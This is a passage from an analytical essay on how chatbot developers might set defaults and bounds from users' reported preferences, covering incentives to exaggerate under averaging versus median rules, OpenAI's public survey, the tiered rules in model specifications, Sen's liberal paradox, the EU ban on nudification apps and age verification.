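Providers can check some complaints against a reliable source, which should expose a false claim about a date. Presenting tastes as errors therefore works best where there is no such source. A provider might also ask a language model to judge whether a correction improves an answer, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' main experiment gives some reason to doubt this method. They planted errors in good answers and had each of two models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. When the larger model fixed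 an error only with feedback, a stronger model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer just 55 percent of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34 percent, though there the researchers had only a rough measure of whether a revision had solved the problem.

The judge tended to fail on the same errors that models couldn't fix without help, and to favour improvements in style. It compared whole answers, so a model checking one specific complaint might do better. Still, automatic checks seem likely to be weakest when users know something the model doesn't, which is when their feedback is most valuable. If a provider rejected every complaint its models couldn't confirm, it would lose some of those corrections, but if it accepted them all, it would let in tastes presented as errors.

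Waiting until many users independently report the same error would limit one person's influence, but it would work less well when many users share a taste. If 40 percent of users like caveats and many of them describe a missing caveat as a missing warning, their complaints will look like strong evidence of a real defect.

Sorting would still be better than adding thumbs ratings directly to the reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A user would have to invent a believable defect instead of just pressing a button, and might fail. But a provider that kept all tastes out of shared training would still have to choose a default tone for people who had never set one, and would need evidence of what those people want.

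## Defaults set from pooled data

When a developer sets a default from many people's reports, what those people could gain by misreporting depends on how hard the default is to change.

### Who keeps the default

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults "overridable starting points". Hints in a conversation can change the default tone or format, but the model should depart from defaults such as objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to.

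Users can change ChatGPT's tone in all their chats by opening their profile menu, choosing Personalization and picking a personality from a list, according to OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*. But they first have to know the list exists, have some idea of what they would prefer and think the change is worth the trouble. New users get the default before they have had a chance to do any of this.

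There seems to be no public figure for the share of chatbot users who customize anything, so we have to rely on research about defaults in other settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default increased people's choice of it by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of a comparison group chooses an option, this corresponds to about three-quarters who would choose it when it is the default. Results varied a lot between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular default.

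This still appears to be the best pooled estimate for defaults specifically. More recent work finds much smaller effects, but it covers nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options alone. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour studies that find an effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses an earlier reanalysis that put the corrected average at 0.04 standard deviations, but objects to treating that average as the main result. The research blog Data Colada likewise calls averages over such different studies meaningless.

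That seems right, since we can learn little about defaults from an average that also covers reminders and calorie labels. But publication bias may have inflated the 0.68 too. People may also be more likely to change a chatbot's default than one on a form, because they see a chatbot's tone every day and can complain about it in the same window, whereas they fill in a pension form once and forget about it.

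### What a default is worth to one user

Suppose a user wants a tone of t, the default is D, and customizing costs c, measured in the same units as the distance from the user's ideal tone. A user who keeps the default loses |D − t|. One who customizes gets exactly t but loses c. A user who takes the better of these two options loses

min(|D − t|, c).

This is always between 0 and c, whatever the default is. A user who cares only about their own instance therefore can't gain more than c by misreporting to change the default. The option to customize also never increases the gain from a given misreport. A lie that brings the default one point closer to a user's ideal saves them at most one point, and less if they would otherwise have customized.

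One person can hardly move the average of a large pool, so the cap matters most for organized groups. If 100,000 people who like blunt answers flooded a developer's feedback form, they might shift the default by several points, but none of them would gain more than c. If c is a minute in a settings menu, they would do better to spend that minute changing the setting themselves. Heavy users have especially little reason to join in, because changing the setting once spares them a bad default in every conversation.

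The cap assumes that customizing gets users what they want. If the nearest available setting leaves a user e points from their ideal, the cap rises to c + e. The cap also assumes that users know they can customize. For those who don't, c is effectively unlimited, although they are unlikely to be working out how to manipulate the default. There is no cap on matters that users can't change, which are bounds rather than defaults.

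### Why moderate users still exaggerate

Suppose five users have ideal tones of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and c is 2. The developer sets the default to the mean of their reports, which is 5 if everyone is honest. The users at 1 and 9 are four points away, so they customize and lose 2 each. The other three keep the default.

The user at 9 can't gain by exaggerating, because they would keep the default only if it rose above 7, and reporting 10 raises it only to 5.2. The user at 6 can gain, because they will keep the default. If they report 10, the default becomes (1 + 4 + 5 + 10 + 9)/5 = 5.8, and their loss falls from 1 to 0.2. The user at 4 can gain the same amount by reporting 0. If both do this, the default returns to 5 and neither can exaggerate any further.

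| Loss to the user who wants | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest (default 5) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| The user at 6 reports 10 (default 5.8) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 6.8 |
| The user at 4 also reports 0 (default 5) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The developer receives reports of 1, 0, 5, 10 and 9, and would conclude that the two users who actually want a 4 and a 6 are the most extreme.

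Without customization, the user at 9 would have exaggerated too, since reporting 10 would have cut their loss from 4 to 3.8. So customization removes the incentive to exaggerate for the extreme users but not for the moderate ones.

The extreme users also have no particular reason to answer honestly, or to answer at all. If the user at 9 ignores the survey and the rest answer honestly, the default falls to (1 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4, and the loss for the user at 6 doubles from 1 to 2.

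If the developer uses the median, the moderates have nothing to gain either, because exaggerating leaves the middle report at 5.

External preferences give extreme users a reason to misreport again. Suppose the user at 9 thinks everybody would be better off with a warm chatbot. Their own instance is already at 9, but three other users keep the default. Under averaging, reporting 10 instead of 9 raises the tone for those three users by 0.2 each, or 0.6 points in total.

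In a pool of a million users with the same mix of tastes, the same lie moves the default by only a millionth of a point, but it does so for 600,000 people, again a total of 0.6 points. The gain from lying therefore shrinks as the pool grows for a self-interested user, but not for one who cares equally about each person affected.

A median default still gives this user no reason to lie, as long as they want the default as close to 9 as possible. But a person might enjoy a 9 and believe that most people need a 3, perhaps because they think warmth makes others complacent. They then have a reason to answer 3 when the developer asks what tone they like. The developer can remove that reason by asking what the default should be, since 3 is then the honest answer. However, this question collects opinions about what suits other people, which may be less accurate than those people's own reports.

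### OpenAI's survey of the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of public views about how the company's models should behave. The study had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and explained their choices.

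OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They agreed often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

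Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed rule changes in two ways. In one, a person read the participants' answers and drafted changes. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes, tested whether each would bring the rules closer to the participants' rankings, and kept those that did. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

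LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that, as a result, OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the new wording, which covers content about a specific politician, party or campaign and still forbids exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

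OpenAI didn't adopt two other proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI considered the risk of large-scale individual targeting too great. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that October, rules out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. Many participants also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off because the feature needed more research and product work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced such a feature in October 2025, but the company had retreated from it by March 2026 after technical problems in testing, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

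### Whether the participants had a reason to misreport

There is no evidence that any participant gave a false ranking to influence the rules, and one who cared only about their own ChatGPT had little to gain by doing so. Each participant was one of about a thousand, and their answers affected the rules only after a researcher or a model had interpreted them and after an internal review, so it would have been hard to guess which lie would help.

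The design was not strategyproof, however. The automated process favoured changes that improved agreement with the rankings. Someone who wanted looser rules on political content could therefore have shifted them slightly in that direction by ranking the most permissive response first, even if they preferred a milder one.

The cap on stakes also doesn't apply where the disagreement was greatest. A participant who disliked ChatGPT's tone could change it in the settings, but one who wanted erotica or tailored political messages could get them only if OpenAI changed its rules. The study covered both defaults and bounds, and much of the disagreement was about bounds.

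Participants with external preferences had more reason to misreport. OpenAI asked them for their own preferences and used the answers to revise rules for everyone. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to Axios, so each participant had far more influence over other people than a rater in a pool that includes everyone affected. Someone who would find tailored political messages useful but fears their effect on elections had to decide which view to report. OpenAI says it designed the study to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider social effects.

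### Ratings that reward exaggeration

Participants in the same study also rated criteria for a good response, and they could have exaggerated these ratings much more easily. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the ratings in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria, such as "present arguments for and against", from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add and rate their own criteria.

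Hitzig and colleagues use the ratings to score a model's responses. For each criterion a response satisfies, their fuller scoring method adds points equal to the criterion's mean rating times the fourth root of its number of raters.

Suppose 16 people rate a criterion and their ratings average 5. The criterion is worth 10 points, which is the average times the fourth root of 16. If one person reports a 10 instead of an honest 4, the average rises by 6/16 and the criterion gains 0.75 points. But a criterion that a participant wrote in has only one rater, because nobody else saw it. If that participant rates it 10 instead of an honest 4, it gains 6 points, eight times as much, and counts for as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average.

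Participants presumably didn't know the formula, and Hitzig and colleagues offer the scores mainly as a research tool, not as a way to set defaults. They warn that training a model to maximize the score could produce checklist-style answers. If a developer used such a score to set a default and published the formula, participants would have good reason to write in what they wanted and rate it 10. Using median ratings would help with the shared criteria, but the developer would first have to show the written-in criteria to more people.

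Hitzig and colleagues also tested the scores on new responses with 982 people. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs of responses, but they predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60 percent of the time.

Other companies have consulted the public too. The *Collective Constitutional AI* project (2024) went further than OpenAI's survey by training a model directly on principles gathered from a representative sample of American adults. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The results, for example that 64 percent fear job losses, are too general to settle a chatbot's default behaviour.

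A developer could also look at what users choose when they customize. OpenAI's *ChatGPT custom instructions* explains that OpenAI uses information from how people use custom instructions to improve its models, for example by teaching them not to overdo an instruction. People have to live with their own settings, so they are less likely to exaggerate in them than in a survey. But the developer learns little from settings about the users who keep the default. In the five-user example, the developer would see a 1, a 9 and three users who had changed nothing. Those three could be content, slightly annoyed or unaware that they had a choice.

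### Several defaults instead of one

OpenAI suggests that future work could define multiple defaults, each reflecting a different perspective and set of values. ChatGPT already offers something similar for tone, since picking one of its ready-made personalities takes less effort than writing instructions.

In the five-user example, suppose the developer offers ready-made tones of 1, 5 and 9, starts everyone at 5, and makes switching easy enough that a user loses only 0.5 by choosing another ready-made tone. The users at 1 and 9 now lose 0.5 each instead of 2, so the total loss falls from 6 to 3. They also have less at stake in the starting point, because they can now lose at most 0.5 wherever it is set.

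This works so well because the ready-made tones happen to match what the extreme users want. Someone still has to choose which tones to offer. Conitzer and colleagues describe multi-winner voting rules, which pick a small, fixed number of answers that together best reflect what voters want. They suggest listing the chosen answers in a single response, but a developer could use such a rule to choose a set of defaults.

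Extreme users would have a reason to exaggerate again if the developer used everyone's reports to choose a limited set of ready-made tones. Suppose there is room for only two, and the developer picks the pair that minimizes the total distance between each user's report and the nearer tone. With honest reports, tones at 1 and 5 give a total of 6, as do tones at 5 and 9, and no other pair does better. Both pairs include 5, so the users at 1 and 9 are competing for the other tone.

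If the user at 9 reports 9.1, leaving them out raises the total to 6.1, and the developer offers 5 and 9.1. The user at 1 can respond by reporting 0.8. The two can keep exaggerating in turn until they report 0 and 10 and are tied again. Whoever wins then gets a ready-made tone one point more extreme than they wanted.

The developer could stop this contest by counting any distance above 2 as 2, because anyone further away can customize instead, which is no worse for them than a distance of 2. A general solution is harder to find. The computer scientists Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos studied rules that treat everyone alike, involve no randomness, and keep the total distance within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible. They proved in 2013 that when such a rule places two points on a line for at least five people, it can prevent manipulation only by putting them at the lowest and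 highest reports. Here those would be 1 and 9, leaving no default for the three users in the middle. With three or more points, no such rule prevents manipulation. Their result leaves out customization, which would limit how much anyone could gain by misreporting.

A developer can remove the incentive to misreport by choosing the options without consulting users, as OpenAI seems to have done with ChatGPT's personalities, but users then depend on the company's judgement. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* lists a personality called Nerdy that is missing from OpenAI's more recent list, so anyone who relied on it now has to write instructions instead.

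A developer that consults people may still miss options they would have liked, because people can only react to what they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment data set, finds that the responses people usually compare are too similar to reveal some of the main ways values differ around the world. Its remedy is to generate deliberately varied responses. A set of defaults based on near-identical responses would offer users little real choice.

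The developer also has to decide which default each new user gets. It could guess from the user's language, country or first few messages, but it would then be relying on other people's data again, and users whose preferences are unusual for their group would get a default that doesn't suit them. It could instead ask each new user to choose, which takes a moment and gives them no reason to lie, since their answer affects only their own instance. But some users will skip the question, and the developer will have to pick a default for them.

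## Who sets the bounds on personalization

Bounds limit how far any user may steer the model, so users can't set them through their own personal layers. A rule may treat adults and children differently, but somebody still has to choose that rule for everyone. OpenAI accepted this in 2023, when it planned to let users customize its models only within limits that society would define.

### Three tiers of rules

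*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) divides the rules for personalized language models into three tiers. Tier One contains fixed restrictions on content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The model's supplier has to enforce these. Tier Two contains restrictions and requirements that the supplier, or a company building an application on the model, chooses to add. For example, the model might be required to present several viewpoints when someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. Tier Three contains the user's preferences, which apply within the limits set by the first two tiers.

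A lower tier can never override a higher one. A user might be allowed to choose a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not a racist one if the supplier had ruled that out. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model should mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, but could respond to a Tier Two violation with a warning or an offer of support.

Suppliers have the most power in this arrangement because their rules bind every application built on their models. Someone who wants to limit other people's instances therefore has more to gain from persuading one supplier than a hundred application companies. Persuading a legislature might work even better, because one company's rules don't bind users who go elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with enough skill and computing power can adapt an openly released model and host it themselves.

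Kirk and colleagues put content that is already illegal in Tier One. They leave open which principles should assign other content to tiers, and most of the disagreement is about those principles.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules are the highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can set or change, then developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which even a hint from the user can override. In ChatGPT, personalization may override only guidelines, so a remembered preference can change the model's tone but can't loosen its rules on weapons.

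OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version is organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. The division of power is much the same as before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

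Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged in the new version and the chain of command fundamentally the same. But OpenAI moved one rule, that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from the root level to the user level. Users can now explicitly override this rule, so it is a default rather than a bound. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this change, though it may make little practical difference.

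In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic distinguishes three parties whose instructions Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. Nobody can lift the hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

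| Kirk and colleagues' tier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable restrictions | Root rules | Hard constraints |
| Providers' choices | System rules and developers' instructions | Anthropic's guidelines and operators' instructions |
| Users' choices | Users' instructions, and the defaults they can change | Users' instructions, within what the operator allows |

The first row matches least closely because Kirk and colleagues' top tier comes from the law, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own top rules, which may forbid things that are legal. The effect on a user is the same, but anyone who wants a company's rule changed has to persuade the company and can't vote it out.

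The company also has its own interests. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with unusual transparency and notes that the constitution openly puts the company's interests generally ahead of those of users and operators.

### A ban that no setting can lift

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a clear Tier One restriction to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

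The ban covers general image generators as well as apps built for this purpose. A company may not put a general image generator on the market if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with it, without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

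The law also prohibits "deployers" from using a system to make such images, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore affects private users mainly through the blocks that companies must put in place. If those blocks work, no user can get the images, whatever their tastes, so nobody has a reason to misreport those tastes.

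A user could still falsely claim that the person in a photograph had consented. That would be a lie about a fact rather than a preference, and a company that accepted the claim without checking would let users expand the options available to them.

### Who wants tight bounds

A user who cares only about their own instance never wants a bound tighter than their own ideal. Suppose a developer caps some feature of the model at B, and the user's ideal level is t. The user gets t if it is below the cap and B otherwise. Raising B can therefore help this user but never hurt them, so a group made up entirely of such users would unanimously accept the widest possible bounds.

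A developer could easily give people a reason to misreport by basing a cap on what they say they want for themselves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe want warmth levels of 2, 4 and 9. If the developer capped warmth at their average of 5, Chloe would get four points less than she wants and nobody else would gain anything. She would also have a reason to report 10, because that would raise the cap. If the cap were set at the highest report instead, all three could have their favourite tone and none of them could do better by lying.

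There are exceptions. Some people want protection from their own future choices. For example, someone who finds a flattering chatbot hard to resist might want it to be unavailable. A lock on that person's own instance might be enough if they couldn't undo it in a weak moment. Wide bounds may also raise prices for everyone if a company passes on the cost of lawsuits or of running many versions of a model.

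Otherwise, people will contest the bounds only if they care what other people's instances do. Some care because those instances can hurt them. For example, the person in a fake nude image may never have used the app that made it. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99 percent of deepfake victims, and that one study linked threats to post sexually explicit media without consent to higher odds of suicide attempts and self-harm. Others suffer no such harm but dislike how strangers use their chatbots, or worry about the chatbots' effects on those strangers.

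### Voting on a cap

Suppose a developer asks three people what cap, from 0 to 10, to put on how graphic the violence in a chatbot's stories can get. The first wants a cap of 9, the second 6 and the third 4, and each wants the cap as close as possible to their own number. All three must care about other people's instances, or have one of the special reasons above, because otherwise they would be content with a cap of 10.

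Suppose three people want the cap on personalization set at 9, 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer averages their answers. If they answer honestly, the cap is (9 + 6 + 4)/3 = 6.33. If the first person says 10 and the third says 0, it falls to (10 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5.33. This benefits the third person, who could lower their answer by four points while the first could raise theirs by only one. The second person can then bring the cap back to 6 by answering 8, at which point all three have misreported what they want.

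The median is 6 if everyone is honest, and it stays at 6 if the first says 10 and the third says 0. On a single scale like this one, the developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by using the median.

Real bounds cover many issues at once. The developer could take a median on each issue separately, and this still works if nobody's view on one issue depends on how the others turn out. Often it does depend. Suppose a developer holds majority votes on two questions, whether to allow adult content and whether to require strict age checks. (With only two options, the majority's choice is the median.)

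- The first person wants adult content and no age checks.
- The second wants adult content with age checks, but would rather have neither than adult content without them.
- The third wants neither.

If everyone votes for their favourite combination, adult content passes and age checks fail, each by two votes to one. The second person gets adult content without age checks, the combination they like least. If that person instead votes against adult content, it fails, and they get their second choice. The developer would conclude that most people oppose adult content, although two of the three would allow it in some form.

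The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies here too. Once people can rank whole sets of rules in any order, no reasonable voting method can prevent every lie that would benefit the voter. A numerical scale also hides an earlier decision, because somebody has to define what counts as a 6 for graphic violence. People who lose the vote on the number can then fight over that definition.

### Sen's liberal paradox

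An obvious alternative is to stop voting on such matters and let everyone decide for themselves. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this can conflict with another attractive principle, the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everybody does.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude and a libertine. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than expose the libertine to it. The libertine would most enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it, and thinks it a waste if nobody does.

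| | The prude | The libertine |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Second | The prude reads it | The libertine reads it |
| Worst | The libertine reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, a liberal society leaves the decision to the prude. So it is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does.
2. If the choice is between the libertine reading it and nobody reading it, the libertine should decide. So it is better that the libertine reads it than that nobody does.
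3. Both of them would rather the prude read it than the libertine. So, by the Pareto principle, it is better that the prude reads it than that the libertine does.

These three judgements form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another is judged better. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while also giving at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

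The paradox arises even when nobody lies. If the prude and the libertine each decide whether to read the book, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't, and neither could do better by pretending to have other tastes. Yet both would prefer that only the prude read it. Likewise, personal control over chatbots can give users no reason to misreport and still produce an outcome that they all like less than another, if they care enough about one another's instances. The earlier result that no rule serves users better than full freedom to choose assumed that they don't.

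Sen took the example as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle, because the unanimous preference in the third step comes from each person's interest in what the other reads. He thought liberty ultimately depends less on rules for collective choice than on people respecting one another's personal choices.

### Waiving a right

Allan Gibbard, of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proposed in 1974 that people may waive their rights and sometimes should. The prude has a right not to read the book, but if they use it, the libertine will read the book, which is the outcome the prude likes least. Gibbard's rule treats a right as waived when using it would lead others to respond in a way that leaves its holder worse off. The prude then reads the book, which both of them prefer to the libertine reading it.

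Sen objected that such a bargain is hard to enforce. Somebody would have to check that the prude was really reading, and it would be odd for a liberal society to do that. A chatbot provider could check more easily because it runs everyone's instances, but it would have to monitor what people do with them.

Gibbard's solution also brings back a reason to lie. Suppose the libertine doesn't want to read the book but would love the prude to have to read it. If the libertine is honest about this, nobody reads it, because neither of them wants to. If the libertine pretends to be eager to read it, the prude waives their right and reads it to keep the libertine from doing so, which is the libertine's favourite outcome. Letting people trade concessions over their instances would likewise reward users who claimed to want extreme content so that others would offer them concessions to give it up.

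The EU ban contains a more practical kind of waiver. Part of the ban doesn't apply if the person in an image consents to its creation. This gives the decision to that person, however strongly the user or the public feels about it. Consent doesn't lift the ban on child sexual abuse material.

### Leaving external preferences out

Some philosophers would prevent the conflict by not counting certain preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose 50 people want a theatre for their own use and 45 want a swimming pool for theirs. If ten people who would use neither vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins 55 to 50. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wishes and again for other people's approval of them.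 He thought equal treatment requires leaving out the admirers' votes.

Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences differs slightly from the distinction between preferences about one's own instance and preferences about other people's. A woman who doesn't want strangers to generate nude images of her has a preference about other people's instances, but Dworkin would call it personal because it concerns her own life. His approach would count it fully. It would exclude the preference of someone who only disapproves of what consenting adults ask a chatbot to write.

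The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, but later argued for excluding all external ones. Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), defended the general practice of filtering preferences before combining them. He also thought people do some of this filtering themselves, because they have to defend their positions in public and merely disliking what others do is a poor defence.

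Filtering out external preferences has a drawback for chatbots, because some of those preferences are kind. If a flattering chatbot makes a lonely user more isolated, the user may still want it, and strangers may be the only people asking for a limit. A developer that filtered out every external preference would ignore those strangers' preferences too. It could still act on evidence that the chatbot harms people, but it would then be counting the harm rather than anyone's preference about it.

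### Presenting distaste as harm

If a developer counts harm but not distaste, people have a reason to describe their distaste as harm. In the vote on graphic violence, suppose the first two people can point to harm above their caps of 9 and 6, while the third finds such stories distasteful. If the developer leaves out the third person's 4 and averages the other two, the cap is 7.5. If the third person claims that anything above a 4 is harmful and the developer believes it, the median of all three is 6, which is closer to the 4 they want. Using the median doesn't prevent this, because the third person reports their preferred cap truthfully and lies only about the reason for it.

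People can present their tastes as harms to get a limit imposed on everyone, much as users can present their tastes as factual errors to change the shared weights. The developer can respond by asking who is harmed, how often and how anyone knows. It is easier to check whether an app produces nude images of real people than whether personalized chatbots will polarize a society, which Kirk and colleagues list among the risks. A requirement for strong evidence would therefore also exclude some real harms that are slow or spread across many people.

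In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt described how American campaigners against pornography and other conduct went from arguing mainly that it was immoral to arguing mainly, by the 1990s, that it was harmful. Their opponents argued that the restrictions were harmful. With both sides claiming harm, the harm principle no longer settled many of these disputes. Harcourt's history doesn't show that the campaigners were lying, because people who find something immoral often sincerely believe it is harmful too, and their dislike may make that easier to believe.

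### Disputes over what users may choose

One of the most public disputes over bounds has been about adult content. Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults in ChatGPT by saying the company was not the world's "elected moral police". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, urged OpenAI to reverse the decision and cited harm to users' mental health. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, argued in the *New York Times* that before going ahead, the company should show evidence that it had dealt with existing mental health risks.

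The National Center on Sexual Exploitation was called Morality in Media until 2015, so its use of harm arguments fits Harcourt's pattern. But nothing suggests that the group privately wants a looser rule than it asks for, so we shouldn't conclude that it misreports what it wants.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some describing it as losing a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. At ChatGPT's size, that is probably hundreds of thousands of people.

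No personal setting could bring GPT-4o back, so users who wanted it had to put pressure on OpenAI. A user who described a mild preference as a deep attachment might have been more persuasive, but the description could have backfired, because OpenAI was already worried about people becoming too dependent on a chatbot. Strong wording doesn't reliably show whether a user was exaggerating, since people who really had lost something important to them would have used the same words.

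Advocacy over the EU ban on nudification apps was more technical. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release reports that the lawmaker Michael McNamara argued for an outright ban because the apps humiliate and degrade real people, most of them women. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that the agreement followed worldwide outrage over nude images people had made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems, provided the systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. The final law also makes safeguards central for general systems. Each side said openly what it wanted the law to prohibit and why, which is how people are supposed to influence legislation.

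To find misreporting in disputes like these, a researcher would need evidence of what people want besides what they ask for. The researcher could ask two randomly chosen groups the same question about a bound, telling one that the developer will use the average answer and the other that it will use the median. If the group told about the average gave more extreme answers, at least some of its members would probably be exaggerating.

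## Bounds that depend on who the user is

A provider may let adults steer a chatbot further than teenagers can, or give security professionals help that it refuses everyone else. What users can get then depends partly on what they say about themselves, so the third premise of the argument for honesty, that the menu is fixed, fails. Users may now misreport facts such as their age, occupation or purpose, even if they are honest about their tastes.

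### One menu inside another

Suppose a chatbot's menu of story violence, on a scale from 0 to 10, goes up to 4 for teenagers and up to 9 for adults. A fifteen-year-old who prefers a 3 can have it without lying. One who wants a 7 gets a 4 by telling the truth and a 7 by claiming to be an adult. Anyone whose favourite is only on the larger menu gains by claiming to qualify for it, so by the menu theorem the rule isn't strategyproof.

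When the adult menu contains the teenage one, adults have no reason to claim to be teenagers, so the provider only has to doubt people who claim to be adults. Their ages are also easier to check than their preferences, because most people have a document showing their date of birth, but no record shows whether a user really prefers a 7. If the provider could establish users' ages independently, the menu would depend on their actual age rather than on what they report, and the premise would hold again.

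### When proof keeps false claimants out

Asking for proof works if providing it is a small burden for people who qualify and a large one for people who don't. Suppose the larger menu is worth 5 more to a user than the smaller one. On the same scale, the burden of proving their age is 1 for an adult, in time and lost privacy, and the burden of passing as an adult is 7 for a teenager, in trouble and risk.

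| | Value of the larger menu | Cost of proof | Net gain | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled user | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| False claimant, strong check | 5 | 7 | −2 | No |
| False claimant, weak check | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

Only entitled users apply under the strong check, but everybody applies under the weak one, so the provider learns nothing from the applications. A check separates the two groups only if proof costs less than 5 for entitled users and more than 5 for everyone else. The economist Michael Spence used the same kind of condition in 1973 to explain how a degree could show employers who was productive even if the course taught nothing.

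In practice, users value the larger menu differently. A teenager who values it at 8 will still pay 7 to get it, and an adult who values it at 0.5 won't bother to prove anything.

A check that works now can also stop working when the provider adds something to the larger menu. If the addition raises that menu's value to a user from 5 to 10, a false claim that puts a burden of 7 on the user becomes worthwhile. OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would be such an addition. The company made it conditional on age checks, and it still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

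### False ages on social media

If a service only asks for a date of birth, users can enter a false one as easily as a true one. BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* describes reporters entering adult ages on several major platforms, none of which asked for proof.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult age on it after signing up with a false date of birth (*A third of children have false social media age of 18+*, 2022). By August 2024 the figure was 22 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. Ofcom published another wave of the survey in April 2025. It cancelled the next wave because the method was no longer feasible, according to the official announcement of *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

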